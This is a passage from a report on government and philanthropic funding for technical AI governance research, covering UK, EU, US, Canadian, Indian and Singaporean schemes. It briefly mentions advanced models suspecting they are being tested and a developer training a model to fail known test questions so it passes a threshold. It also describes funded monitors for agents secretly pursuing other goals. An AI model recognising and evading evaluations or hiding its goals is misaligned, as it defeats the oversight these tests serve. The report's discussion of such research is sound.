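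The sum is larger partly because the institute brought in other funders, including Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes, philanthropists, and technology companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other contributions are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how much came from British taxpayers. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not affect the selection of projects. Some partners support researchers in their own countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that four Canadians received their grants through Canada's programme.

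Demand was also greater, with more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from eight countries. About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, roughly the same as for the systemic grants, so more money did not make the competition easier. The institute helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and 60% of them received a grant.

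One of the three projects the institute describes in detail is about institutions. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with which rules will lead self-interested people to behave in a desired way. In one well-known type of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nobody can gain by bidding less than they think the item is worth, so the best strategy is to bid honestly, and the auctioneer does not have to check that people do. The team wants similar "rules of the game" for deployed AI systems.

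They also study what an AI system should remember. A human employee who has been caught by one inspection will recognise the next, but a developer can make an AI system forget. A tester could then put the system in the same situation many times without it learning which occasions are tests. This could help oversight because some advanced models already suspect that they are being tested. But the method would need the developer's cooperation, and a system might still recognise a test from features of the test itself.

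LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another verifies them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This design may make the system safer and easier to supervise, but this kind of verification would not show a foreign inspector how much computing someone had used or whether customers were getting the model that an auditor had tested. The third project, at Stanford, is also mainly about safety and aims to make the outcome of training more predictable. OpenAI lists cryptography among the fund's subjects, so some of the other 57 grants may be closer to technical AI governance.

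The Alignment Project is adjacent to technical AI governance because the research it funds could be used for governance, though that is not the fund's purpose. It shows that the institute can attract other funders, find hundreds of applicants and make grants of up to £1 million in a field it has decided to build. The institute has not tried this for verification. The project's method would suit that subject well because governments are more likely to trust a system for checking an international agreement if they paid for its development together.

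Even alignment funding has been irregular. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute promised a second round for the summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Two of its three schemes had promised a further round that did not arrive on time. Academics cannot rely much on such promises when planning to hire a doctoral student for three or four years.

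### Can mathematics guarantee that an AI system is safe?

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme initially sought mathematical proof covering every situation a system could meet, a more ambitious goal than testing.

Such a proof needs a "world model" (a mathematical description of the system's surroundings) and a specification of what must not happen and how unlikely it has to be. An AI can then design a controller, the part that makes decisions, and supply a certificate that the controller meets the specification. Finding the certificate may be very hard, but a simple program can check it, so the people relying on the system do not have to trust the AI that designed the controller.

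Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads a project on one kind, called a supermartingale certificate. It gives every possible state of the system a score that is never negative and is at least 1 in any state that counts as a failure. If the score never rises on average from one step to the next, then:

chance of ever failing ≤ score at the start

In an invented example, an AI controls an electricity grid. Each minute, the grid moves one step closer to a blackout with probability 1/3 or one step further away with probability 2/3. A state n steps from a blackout scores (1/2)^n, so a blackout itself scores 1. From any other state, a step closer doubles the score and a step away halves it. The average new score is therefore (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1 times the old score, so the condition holds. A grid that starts ten steps from a blackout has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever having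 one. The checker establishes this without simulating the grid.

A regulator could use this method directly by setting the highest acceptable chance of failure and asking for a certificate. The weak point is the world model. If the real odds in the example were even, a blackout would eventually be certain, but the certificate would still pass the check. Engineers can describe a power grid fairly well, but nobody has a comparable description of a chatbot's millions of users or a precise definition of every harmful answer. The method is therefore a poor fit for the general-purpose models that worry most people in AI governance.

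ARIA has since changed the programme's direction. *Rolling opportunity seeds*, an older ARIA funding document, places it under "Mathematics for Safe AI". It now belongs to a group called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", and ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. The theory teams were to create languages in which people could later verify AI systems. Under the new aim, AI verifies systems that may be ordinary software or machinery. ARIA is taking applications for a cybersecurity track, while some of the early theory projects have closed.

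This is a sensible response to AI's recent progress in writing computer-checked proofs, which has made verification practical on a larger scale. The programme is now less directly useful to technical AI governance. Secure software would still help, since a flexHEG needs firmware without exploitable bugs and auditors need systems that do not leak model weights. The programme also has a strand on "sociotechnical integration", or how people and institutions would use its tools. But the more ARIA concentrates on defending infrastructure, the less it will contribute to checking the companies that develop AI.

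### How could AI agents prove what they have done?

Scaling Trust, the newer of ARIA's programmes, is about AI agents that negotiate and work together for different owners. For example, one firm's purchasing agent might agree a price with another firm's sales agent. Each firm would want assurance that the other's agent was authorised to make the deal and would not leak secrets. ARIA published its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) in February and has backed the programme with nearly £50 million.

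Teams can apply for £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months, with possible renewal, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, *ARIA*. The maximum is 15 times that of the Challenge Fund. ARIA reviews applications every quarter. The call includes tools for "verifiable reporting", according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, and software is open source by default.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a first group of projects, parts of which would be useful to governance. One part is a set of sandboxes for agents, built on secure enclaves. An auditor's agent could in principle examine a company's records inside a sandbox and take away only the agreed findings. Amanda Prorok's team at the University of Cambridge is putting watermarks into robots' movements, as part of a project on certifying the policies that control them. If the watermark is reliable, an observer could confirm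 that a robot is running the approved policy without opening it up. Zero-knowledge proofs leave a similar problem open for language models, which is how to confirm that the public is using the same system that the auditor tested.

ARIA is also funding research on self-proving models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. Asked for the largest number that divides both 91 and 65, such a model might answer 13 and add that 13 = 3 × 65 − 2 × 91. Anyone can confirm that 13 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that any number dividing both must also divide 13, so no larger one exists. The user can therefore check the answer without trusting the model. The proof shows that the answer is right, regardless of which model gave it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof for an audit would show only that a particular model gave the answer. The approach works only for questions whose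 answers can be proved in this way, which excludes many of the judgements that regulators care about.

ARIA plans to have others attack the work it funds. It offered a contractor up to £10 million, about a fifth of the programme's budget, to build an arena over up to three years, according to a spring 2026 advertisement from Innovate UK Business Connect. Agents and tools will compete there on open-ended tasks against opponents trying to defeat them. A standing arena is an improvement on earlier schemes in the field, which mostly left each team to arrange its own tests, because few people will trust a verification tool that only its inventors have tried to break.

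Some smaller grants are relevant to chip security, although they don't mention it. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven projects on verification in the physical world, each with initial funding of up to £500,000. Some use physical unclonable functions, which are random material fingerprints of the kind Longview wanted in seals for AI chips. For example, an inspector can record how an object responds to light and later check that the response is the same. At the University of Sheffield, Luke Brunswick is making such fingerprints from quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, and a group at Imperial College London is using random pools of DNA. ARIA selected these projects with 3D printing, biology and supply chains in mind, so someone would still have to adapt them to AI hardware.

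Scaling Trust is adjacent to technical AI governance for a similar reason. ARIA funds work on secure cooperation between AI agents and judges its success by whether people can safely rely on them. A government that wants to monitor AI developers would have to take the programme's tools and build the rest of the monitoring system itself.

### The institute's own research

Besides giving grants, the AI Security Institute employs staff who do much of the technical AI governance work that the government pays for. It describes its purpose as research "to enable advanced AI governance", which is almost a definition of the field. In 2026, for example, it compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through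 most of 2025. If ministers limited access to a dangerous closed model, they might therefore gain only a few months before open models caught up.

On 24 October 2026, the government announced a further £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is more than three times the combined budgets of the Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and the first phase of the systemic grants. The government did not say how many years the money would cover or whether any of it would fund outside research.

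In-house work has a clear advantage for testing, because the institute has early access to companies' models that few academics could get. The case for it is weaker for verification. Other countries would have reason to doubt a tool that one government had developed in secret, and British officials cannot easily publish an attack on a system that Britain relies on. University researchers can develop tools openly and publish such attacks. In late 2026, their main opportunities for UK public funding in this area were ARIA's rolling calls on AI agents and cybersecurity.

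## What have other governments funded?

The British government has had no scheme dedicated to technical AI governance, but the European Union has had three since 2024, all connected with enforcing its AI Act. Other governments support the field mainly through broader programmes on safe or responsible AI. The United States has a large budget for measuring AI, but few open calls let outside researchers apply for it.

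| Scheme | Type | Budget | Awards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU contracts to help enforce the AI Act | Dedicated | €9.08 million | Up to six contracts | Work runs to about the end of 2028 |
| EU research grants on assessing general-purpose AI | Dedicated | €7 million | Two projects | Closed to applicants |
| EU pilot of AI testing facilities | Dedicated | €1.5 million | One project planned | Closed to applicants in May 2024 |
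| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Adjacent | $10.9 million in the first round | Not established | Archived |
| Canadian AI safety research programme | Adjacent | C$27 million | At least 20 projects | Running |
| IndiaAI Safe and Trusted AI | Inclusive | Not established | 13 projects | Second group chosen in October 2025 |
| Singapore research and governance call | Inclusive | Up to S$1.2 million per project | Not established | Projects due to start in January 2026 |

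### Contracts to enforce the AI Act

In a 2025 tender notice titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Commission's AI Office invited contractors to help develop tests for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and gives the AI Office the power to evaluate these models and investigate their risks. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict the model's availability. Officials need good tests before they can take such a step.

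The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the EU AI Office's tender at €9.08 million, split into six contracts (lots). Five cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of human control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks such as damage to democracy. The sixth pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

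The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* describes an EU tender with six lots. It gives budgets of €2 million for work on cyber-attacks, €1.8 million each for CBRN weapons and loss of control, and €1.2 million for manipulation, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two lots. The post presents the tender as an example of public money that AI safety organisations were missing out on.

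Work on each risk includes workshops in which the contractor and the AI Office build a risk model, or an account of how AI could contribute to serious harm. In an invented example, someone who attacks a hospital's computers has to find a flaw, break in and avoid detection:

chance of success = chance of finding a flaw × chance of breaking in × chance of avoiding detection

If these chances are 20%, 50% and 10%, an attack succeeds 1% of the time. An AI model that raised the chance of finding a flaw from 20% to 80% would raise the total to 4%. The AI Office could decide how much extra risk was too much, then work backwards to a threshold, such as a score on a test of how well a model finds flaws. The contractor would build that test and write a standard procedure for reporting the results.

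Contractors may also have to run uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, such as web search. Suppose 35 of 100 people complete a task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it without. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the groups are small enough for luck to matter:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) ≈ 12 percentage points

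The true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 points. A developer threatened with restrictions would cite the lower figure. Halving the margin of error would take 800 people, four times as many, so convincing studies are expensive.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN contract. Its partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) also names three subcontractors, including GovAI. If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year for three years. That will not pay for many large uplift studies on top of the workshops, tests and regular briefings.

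The contractors can save money by reusing existing tests. SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt its Virology Capabilities Test for the Commission and write new tests where there are gaps. It will also have human experts take tests so that officials can compare their scores with a model's. A model's score of 60% is much more worrying if specialists average 30% than if they average 90%.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the sociotechnical contract, which started in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. It will produce risk models, evaluations and a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, so it knows the rules well but may be slower than a newcomer to notice their weaknesses.

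The EU also needs to check AI products, which is mostly a job for national authorities. Kai Zenner, an adviser at the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that most member states were almost broke and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. Shared testing facilities could help, and in 2024 the EU offered €1.5 million for a pilot, according to EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. The winner had to deliver a tested set of procedures and tools, training material for national authorities and advice on setting up permanent facilities, according to the pilot's page on Ideal-ist, a site for research applicants. It is unclear what the pilot produced.

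### A grant and a contract for the same problem

The EU also offered grants for testing general-purpose AI through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* lists CBRN and cyber threats among the subjects applicants could study. A team with an idea for a biological-weapons test could therefore have applied for either a Horizon grant or an AI Office contract, and the grant would have given it much more freedom.

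| | Horizon Europe grant | AI Office contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The researchers, within a broad topic | The AI Office |
| Who owns the result? | Normally the researchers | Normally the EU |
| Who can see it? | Anyone, unless there is a good reason for secrecy | The Commission keeps new tests private |
| What does the money buy? | New methods, shown to work in a relevant setting | Tests, reports and advice for officials |

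Horizon applicants could propose to forecast the abilities of future models, study a particular risk, or examine what happens inside a model when a new ability appears, and they could choose their method. The AI Office's contractors have to study the risk named in their lot and develop risk models and thresholds with officials. They may also have to carry out an evaluation at short notice, which would be difficult for a university group whose doctoral students need to finish their theses.

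Horizon researchers have to make example tests available to developers and policymakers. If they have a legitimate reason to withhold results, they must explain how those groups will get access. In the AI Office's contracts, by contrast, new evaluation tools are "private to the Commission".

Secrecy makes it harder to cheat. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the AI Office takes a closer look at any model that scores above 35%. A developer that has seen 30% of the questions could train the model to fail them:

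score after cheating = 40% × (1 − 0.30) = 28%

The model would pass while remaining as dangerous as before. But secret tests can contain mistakes that outside researchers would have found, and a developer can fairly complain if officials restrict its product because of a test it cannot examine. The Commission could reduce these problems by publishing the method and a few sample questions while keeping the rest private.

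Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* reports that 28 teams applied for the grants and the EU chose two, a success rate of about 7%, similar to that of the British schemes. Applicants requested €75.2 million in total for the 20 proposals that reviewers judged good enough to fund, almost 11 times the budget. Seven proposals scored at least 14 out of 15, but the cut-off was 14.5. Other funders could find good projects with little effort if the EU, with the applicants' permission, shared the proposals that narrowly missed out.

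The grants were also slow. Applications closed on 2 October 2025, and EU rules allow up to five months for a decision and three more to sign the agreement, so some researchers may have waited until June 2026 to start. The British institute could decide on Challenge Fund applications in eight to ten weeks. Developers may replace the models a method was designed for during the several years a Horizon team spends on it. That matters less for a general method, such as a way to forecast new abilities, than for a particular set of questions.

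Horizon funding was also restricted by nationality, and Ideal-ist says that only organisations from the EU and eight other countries, including the UK and Canada, could take part. The United States was not among them, so American evaluators such as METR could not join, even though many leading models are American. The EU wanted to protect its strategic interests, but the rule excluded some of the people with the most experience of testing advanced models.

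### How much American money reaches outside researchers?

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, started its main AI safety programme before 2024. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF wanted systems that researchers could show to be safe with high confidence, even in extreme situations, and ways to monitor systems for unsafe behaviour. Regulators could use such methods, but NSF did not ask for regulatory tools, so the programme was adjacent to technical AI governance.

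NSF awarded $10.9 million in the programme's first round. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme to pass on to researchers, which let it use NSF's reviewers and university contacts. Anyone who adds up public and philanthropic spending could therefore count that $5 million twice. NSF has since archived the programme.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, now has a larger role. It hosts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Cummings (2026) reports in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* that CAISI received $55 million in the 2026 federal spending bill, its largest allocation so far. But the article's publisher, the grant-search company Granted, elsewhere describes the $55 million as NIST's budget for AI measurement, so CAISI may have to share it with other parts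 of the agency.

NIST's overall funding rose 21% to $1.847 billion in the 2026 budget, while NSF took a modest cut, according to Granted. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of NIST's AI centre, now called CAISI, but this did not lead to a smaller budget for measuring AI. The centre's priorities did change, and the administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, including national security evaluations and analysis of global competition in AI, according to its website. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

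American university researchers can work with CAISI mainly by taking a government job, becoming a guest researcher or arranging a collaboration through a nonprofit, so a bigger CAISI budget may not mean more grants for them. CAISI does buy some outside work, including biological evaluations from SecureBio, which won that contract before its European one. NIST has also put $20 million into two AI centres with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. Granted points out that the two AI centres are collaborations that other researchers cannot simply apply to join.

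NIST's measurement science grants are a more open route, though they cover many subjects besides AI. They also show how uncertain federal funding became in 2025. NIST had planned to accept applications until March 2026 but closed the call on 13 May 2025, according to Granted's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs*. The reason is not public. NIST then issued a new call with grants of $10,000 to $500,000 a year for up to five years, Granted reports. The maximum total of $2.5 million is about twice SFF's largest recommendation for AI hardware.

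CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is the closest of these activities to what philanthropists have funded. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes joint research on how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can share its staff and equipment with a partner but cannot pay the partner. OpenMined therefore still depends on other funders, such as Coefficient Giving. It gains a government user with real evaluations to run, which private donors could not easily have provided.

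### Small grants from Canada

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024. According to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the government directs some of the research the institute supports, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds other projects that researchers propose. CIFAR's programme has C$27 million in federal money. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that it would focus at first on known and emerging risks rather than on the possibility that AI could one day threaten humanity's survival. Coefficient Giving's governance call, by contrast, required a connection to global catastrophes.

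CIFAR awarded its first ten grants in June 2025. Each provided C$100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). That would hardly cover two full salaries, so the grants suit researchers who already have a laboratory and want to test an idea.

Some of the ten projects could help auditors. One, led by Yoshua Bengio, looks for the hidden reasons behind a language model's decisions, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. If a bank's model rejected a loan because of the applicant's address but gave low income as the reason, an auditor who read only its explanation would miss the discrimination. Another tries to stop models memorising private information in their training data. This is mainly safety research,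 but a privacy regulator could use the same methods to check whether a model had memorised people's records.

CIFAR aimed its second group of grants at a different set of researchers, asking for projects led by people in the social sciences and humanities (*Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, 2025). According to CIFAR, the eight winners in 2026 include projects on Indigenous peoples' control of their data and on certifying AI for professional roles. Certification requires both technical and social expertise. An engineer can measure how often an AI system gives wrong medical advice, but somebody also has to decide which errors should disqualify it and who is responsible for them.

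CIFAR has announced about C$4.4 million in funding, a sixth of its C$27 million budget. The first ten grants came to C$1 million, two larger projects to C$1.4 million and the eight newer grants to just over C$1 million. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) also lists C$1 million for a global AI safety initiative, apparently the British-led Alignment Project. CIFAR may have committed more to researchers' posts or future rounds, but on these figures it could afford larger grants for the most successful early projects.

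### Detecting fakes in Canada, India and Singapore

Several countries have spent public money on detecting fake images, voices and videos. Detection counts as technical AI governance when it helps enforce a rule, for example by showing that someone broke a law on labelling AI-generated content. It can also help courts judge evidence. According to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*, CIFAR's two larger projects received C$700,000 each, and one aims to protect courts from synthetic evidence. The other studies how AI treats people who speak different dialects.

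Three of the five projects that India's government chose in October 2025 were for detecting fakes, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). One is a system for detecting fake voices in real time. Another covers audio, video and forged signatures. Its partners include Himachal Pradesh's state forensic service, which should help the researchers design something investigators can use. Singapore and South Korea also ran a joint call for research on deepfake detection, which closed in June 2025, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants.

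A detector can be very accurate in the laboratory and still mislead a court. Suppose one recording in 100 is fake and a detector gives the right answer 95% of the time, for real and fake recordings alike. In 10,000 recordings, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 fakes. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones:

chance that a flagged recording is fake = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

A judge who treated the detector's result as proof would reject five real recordings for every fake. The result is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a recording. If half the recordings in a group were fake, 95% of those the detector flagged would be fake. Forgers can also keep changing a recording until a detector they own no longer flags it. Researchers on one of the Indian projects are trying to make their detector harder to fool this way.

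### Audits in India and agents in Singapore

IndiaAI, the government body that chose the detection projects, comes closer than Canada to asking for technical AI governance by name. It selected its first eight projects in October 2024. Their themes included "AI Governance Testing" and "Algorithm Auditing Tools", as well as related subjects such as privacy tools and ways to make a model forget data (News On AIR, 2024).

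IndiaAI chose five of the more than 400 proposals in the second round, just over 1%. Besides the three detectors, it chose a tool for finding security flaws in language models and a benchmark for gender bias in AI for agriculture. A chatbot that gave women worse farming advice would be a serious problem in India, but Coefficient Giving's governance call did not cover that problem. The Press Information Bureau gives no budget for any of the five projects, so it is impossible to compare the scheme's size with others.

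Singapore's call also covered a broad range of topics. In its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025), AI Singapore, the national AI programme, offered universities and research institutes in Singapore up to S$1.2 million per project over three years. Applicants had to choose from four themes: discrimination, copyright, social resilience and the control of AI agents. For the agent theme, AI Singapore wanted projects to combine technical ways to assess agents with rules on who is responsible for them. This theme overlaps with ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, although AI Singapore focused more on accountability and ARIA on secure cooperation between agents.

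AI Singapore required every team to include both technical experts and people from the social sciences, humanities or arts. The technical side could receive up to S$900,000 and the other side up to S$300,000. This encourages collaboration better than recommending it, as many funders do, because each side has its own money and neither can treat the other as an afterthought. AI Singapore planned to announce the winners in November 2025 and start projects on 1 January 2026. It is unclear which projects it chose. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information has since announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030 (*Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan*, 2026), but that sum covers AI research in general.

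### Tests for today's laws, tools for future treaties

None of these schemes lists the verification of international agreements as a priority, although SFF and Longview hoped that their hardware projects would make such agreements possible. Governments mostly asked for ways to test models, measure bias and detect fakes, because officials already have an AI Act to enforce and judges already have to deal with suspicious recordings. No treaty limits the training of AI models, so a minister would find it hard to justify spending millions of pounds or euros on checking compliance with an agreement that might never exist.

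Governments need to start developing verification tools before they sign a treaty, since flexHEGs, for one, would take years to reach most AI chips. States also have less reason to negotiate if verification is not possible, because each would expect the other to cheat. Private donors can pay for early prototypes, but only governments can arrange for rival states to inspect them and try to break them together. A modest public programme would be worth having even if a treaty were unlikely.

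Some research that governments already fund would be useful for a treaty. For example, two states might agree not to release models above a certain level of hacking skill. They would need a risk model to choose the level and a test to measure it, much the same work that the AI Office is buying. However, neither state would accept a test that the other kept private, and a fully public test would be easy to train against.

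The confidential evaluations that CAISI and OpenMined are studying are a possible solution, because both states could check how a test is run without making its questions public. They would still have to agree on who writes the questions and whose chips to trust. A government that wants to prepare for a treaty without committing to one could start by running such a test with an ally.

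## What have other foundations and AI companies funded?

Besides Coefficient Giving and the donors behind the two hardware calls, AI companies and several foundations have funded work useful to technical AI governance since 2024. Few of them use that term. Some focus on the risk of a global catastrophe and others on people whom AI systems already harm, so they fund different work, but both groups need reliable ways to examine systems that companies control.

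### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body. They and four philanthropic partners, including Jaan Tallinn, pledged over $10 million for independent researchers. Tallinn later provided most of the money for SFF's hardware round. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies created the fund because AI was advancing quickly and needed more academic safety research, and because they had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find flaws in their models.

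The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. It approached researchers itself for the initial grants in spring 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed.

A call in December 2024 came closer to governance. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for projects lasting no more than a year, and one of its subjects was "agent governance infrastructure". The fund wanted cryptographic identities for AI agents, a more secure version of the identifiers that the AI Security Institute had suggested. One could work like this:

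1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and enters the public key in a register under its own name.
2. The agent signs each order with the private key.
3. The seller checks the signature against the public key and refuses the order if they do not match.
4. If the order causes harm, an investigator looks up the key and finds the company.

A valid signature shows only that the sender had the private key. A thief who copied the key could run a different agent under the same name, and the company could change the agent's instructions without changing its key. The fund therefore also wanted methods for detecting tampering and for tracking authorised changes to an agent.

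The same call covered synthetic media. An AI company can attach signed information about a picture's origin, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. A watermark hidden in the pixels is more likely to survive a screenshot, though an attacker may be able to remove it or add a forged one to a genuine photograph. The fund wanted tests of how well such methods resist attack, which would help a government decide whether to require them.

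In December 2025 the forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, from this call and others on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The average was about $455,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports over 100 proposals and lists the winning titles. None mentions agent identities or synthetic media, so the parts of the call closest to governance may have produced no grants. Seven of the projects could still help regulators, judging by their titles:

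| Recipient | Subject | Possible use in governance |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Deciding when a model needs restrictions |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from agents that can operate a computer | Deciding when a model needs restrictions |
| Nemesys Insights | How much AI helps people in work on industrial control systems | Estimating the risk that a model adds |
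| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI | Estimating the risk that a model adds |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that look for agents secretly pursuing other goals, without seeing inside the model | Supervision by outsiders with black-box access |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Supervising systems that have no single operator |
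| University of Toronto | How sanctions affect groups of AI agents | Designing rules for agents |

The other four concern biological threats, AI-designed experiments and how well language models withstand attacks. Applicants to the agent call had waited more than ten months for this announcement. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close down, which may explain some of the delay. The forum has run the fund itself since then and plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

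### Neutral verifiers from middle powers

In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million. The funders had in mind "middle powers" such as the UK, the Netherlands, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* argues that American or Chinese developers will almost certainly build the first AI systems able to automate AI research, probably within a decade. Each generation of AI might then build the next one faster, until whoever controlled it had power nobody else could check. Astralis believes middle powers can still influence events, for example as suppliers of chip technology, independent evaluators, or neutral parties that verify agreements.

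A middle power could host the neutral computer that Shavit's plan for inspecting training runs requires. China and the US would not trust each other's computers, but both might accept one in Switzerland that their own engineers had examined. A middle power could also write and keep the secret questions for a shared test of dangerous skills.

But few countries are truly neutral. Most of the countries Astralis lists are American allies, so China would have reason to doubt their inspectors. Switzerland and Singapore are more plausible choices. Singapore has already brought together researchers from the US, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

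Astralis's call named verification and independent evaluation, but also welcomed writers and people who organise meetings. It partly replaced Open Philanthropy's governance call. Julian Hazell, who had announced that call, drafted this one with Oscar Delaney. As with the earlier call, the first application was meant to take less than an hour. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and Astralis expected to make final decisions within eight weeks.

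### Broad money from Hewlett and the Future of Life Institute

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced in July that it aimed to give $100 million by 2031 to a new initiative on emerging technology and security. It argues that the public sees industry moving quickly and government slowly, and doubts that either can balance innovation and security alone. Hewlett wants universities, think tanks and charities to bridge the gap with practical work on near-term problems. Its priorities are protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled threats, reducing the security risks of new technologies and supporting global governance.

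Hewlett's initiative is adjacent to technical AI governance and covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. If Hewlett divided the money equally among the three, AI would receive less than $7 million a year, for everything from hospital security to international rules. The amount that will go to technical tools is unknown.

The Future of Life Institute, which also helped pay for SFF's hardware round, has been more concerned with the concentration of power. In 2024 it offered up to $4 million for projects to stop AI from concentrating wealth, information and political authority in a few hands. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* warns of two opposite dangers: governments that use AI for mass surveillance, and companies more powerful than elected governments. Most of the 13 awards went to journalism, law and social research, but two are directly relevant to technical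 AI governance.

One award pays OpenMined to show that news organisations and other data owners can keep their material on their own computers and receive a payment each time someone queries it. OpenMined's audit software follows the same principle. The other award pays the Center for AI Safety to prepare its own funding call on safeguards that still work after someone retrains an open model. If such safeguards worked, governments could allow the release of open models they would otherwise have to restrict.

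The Future of Life Institute also made grants of $15,000 each for designs of global institutions, including an agency to manage projects on human-level AI (*FLI announces 16 grants for problem solving AI*). A grant of that size pays for a paper but not for testing the tools such an agency would need.

### Better tests and AI insurance

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, aimed partly to improve AI tests with its 2026 call on trustworthy AI. It wanted tests that measure the ability they are supposed to measure (construct validity) and whose results predict what a model will do in real use (predictive validity). A law that restricts models on the basis of a test needs the test to have both. The call offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for ambitious ones, over one to three years. It was adjacent to technical AI governance, because Schmidt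 was more interested in the basic science than in regulation.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* complains that many tests are brittle, easy to train for or highly correlated with each other. Correlation matters because ten tests that make the same mistakes are hardly better than one. Suppose a regulator averages n equally accurate tests, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Then:

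number of independent tests that would be as accurate = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

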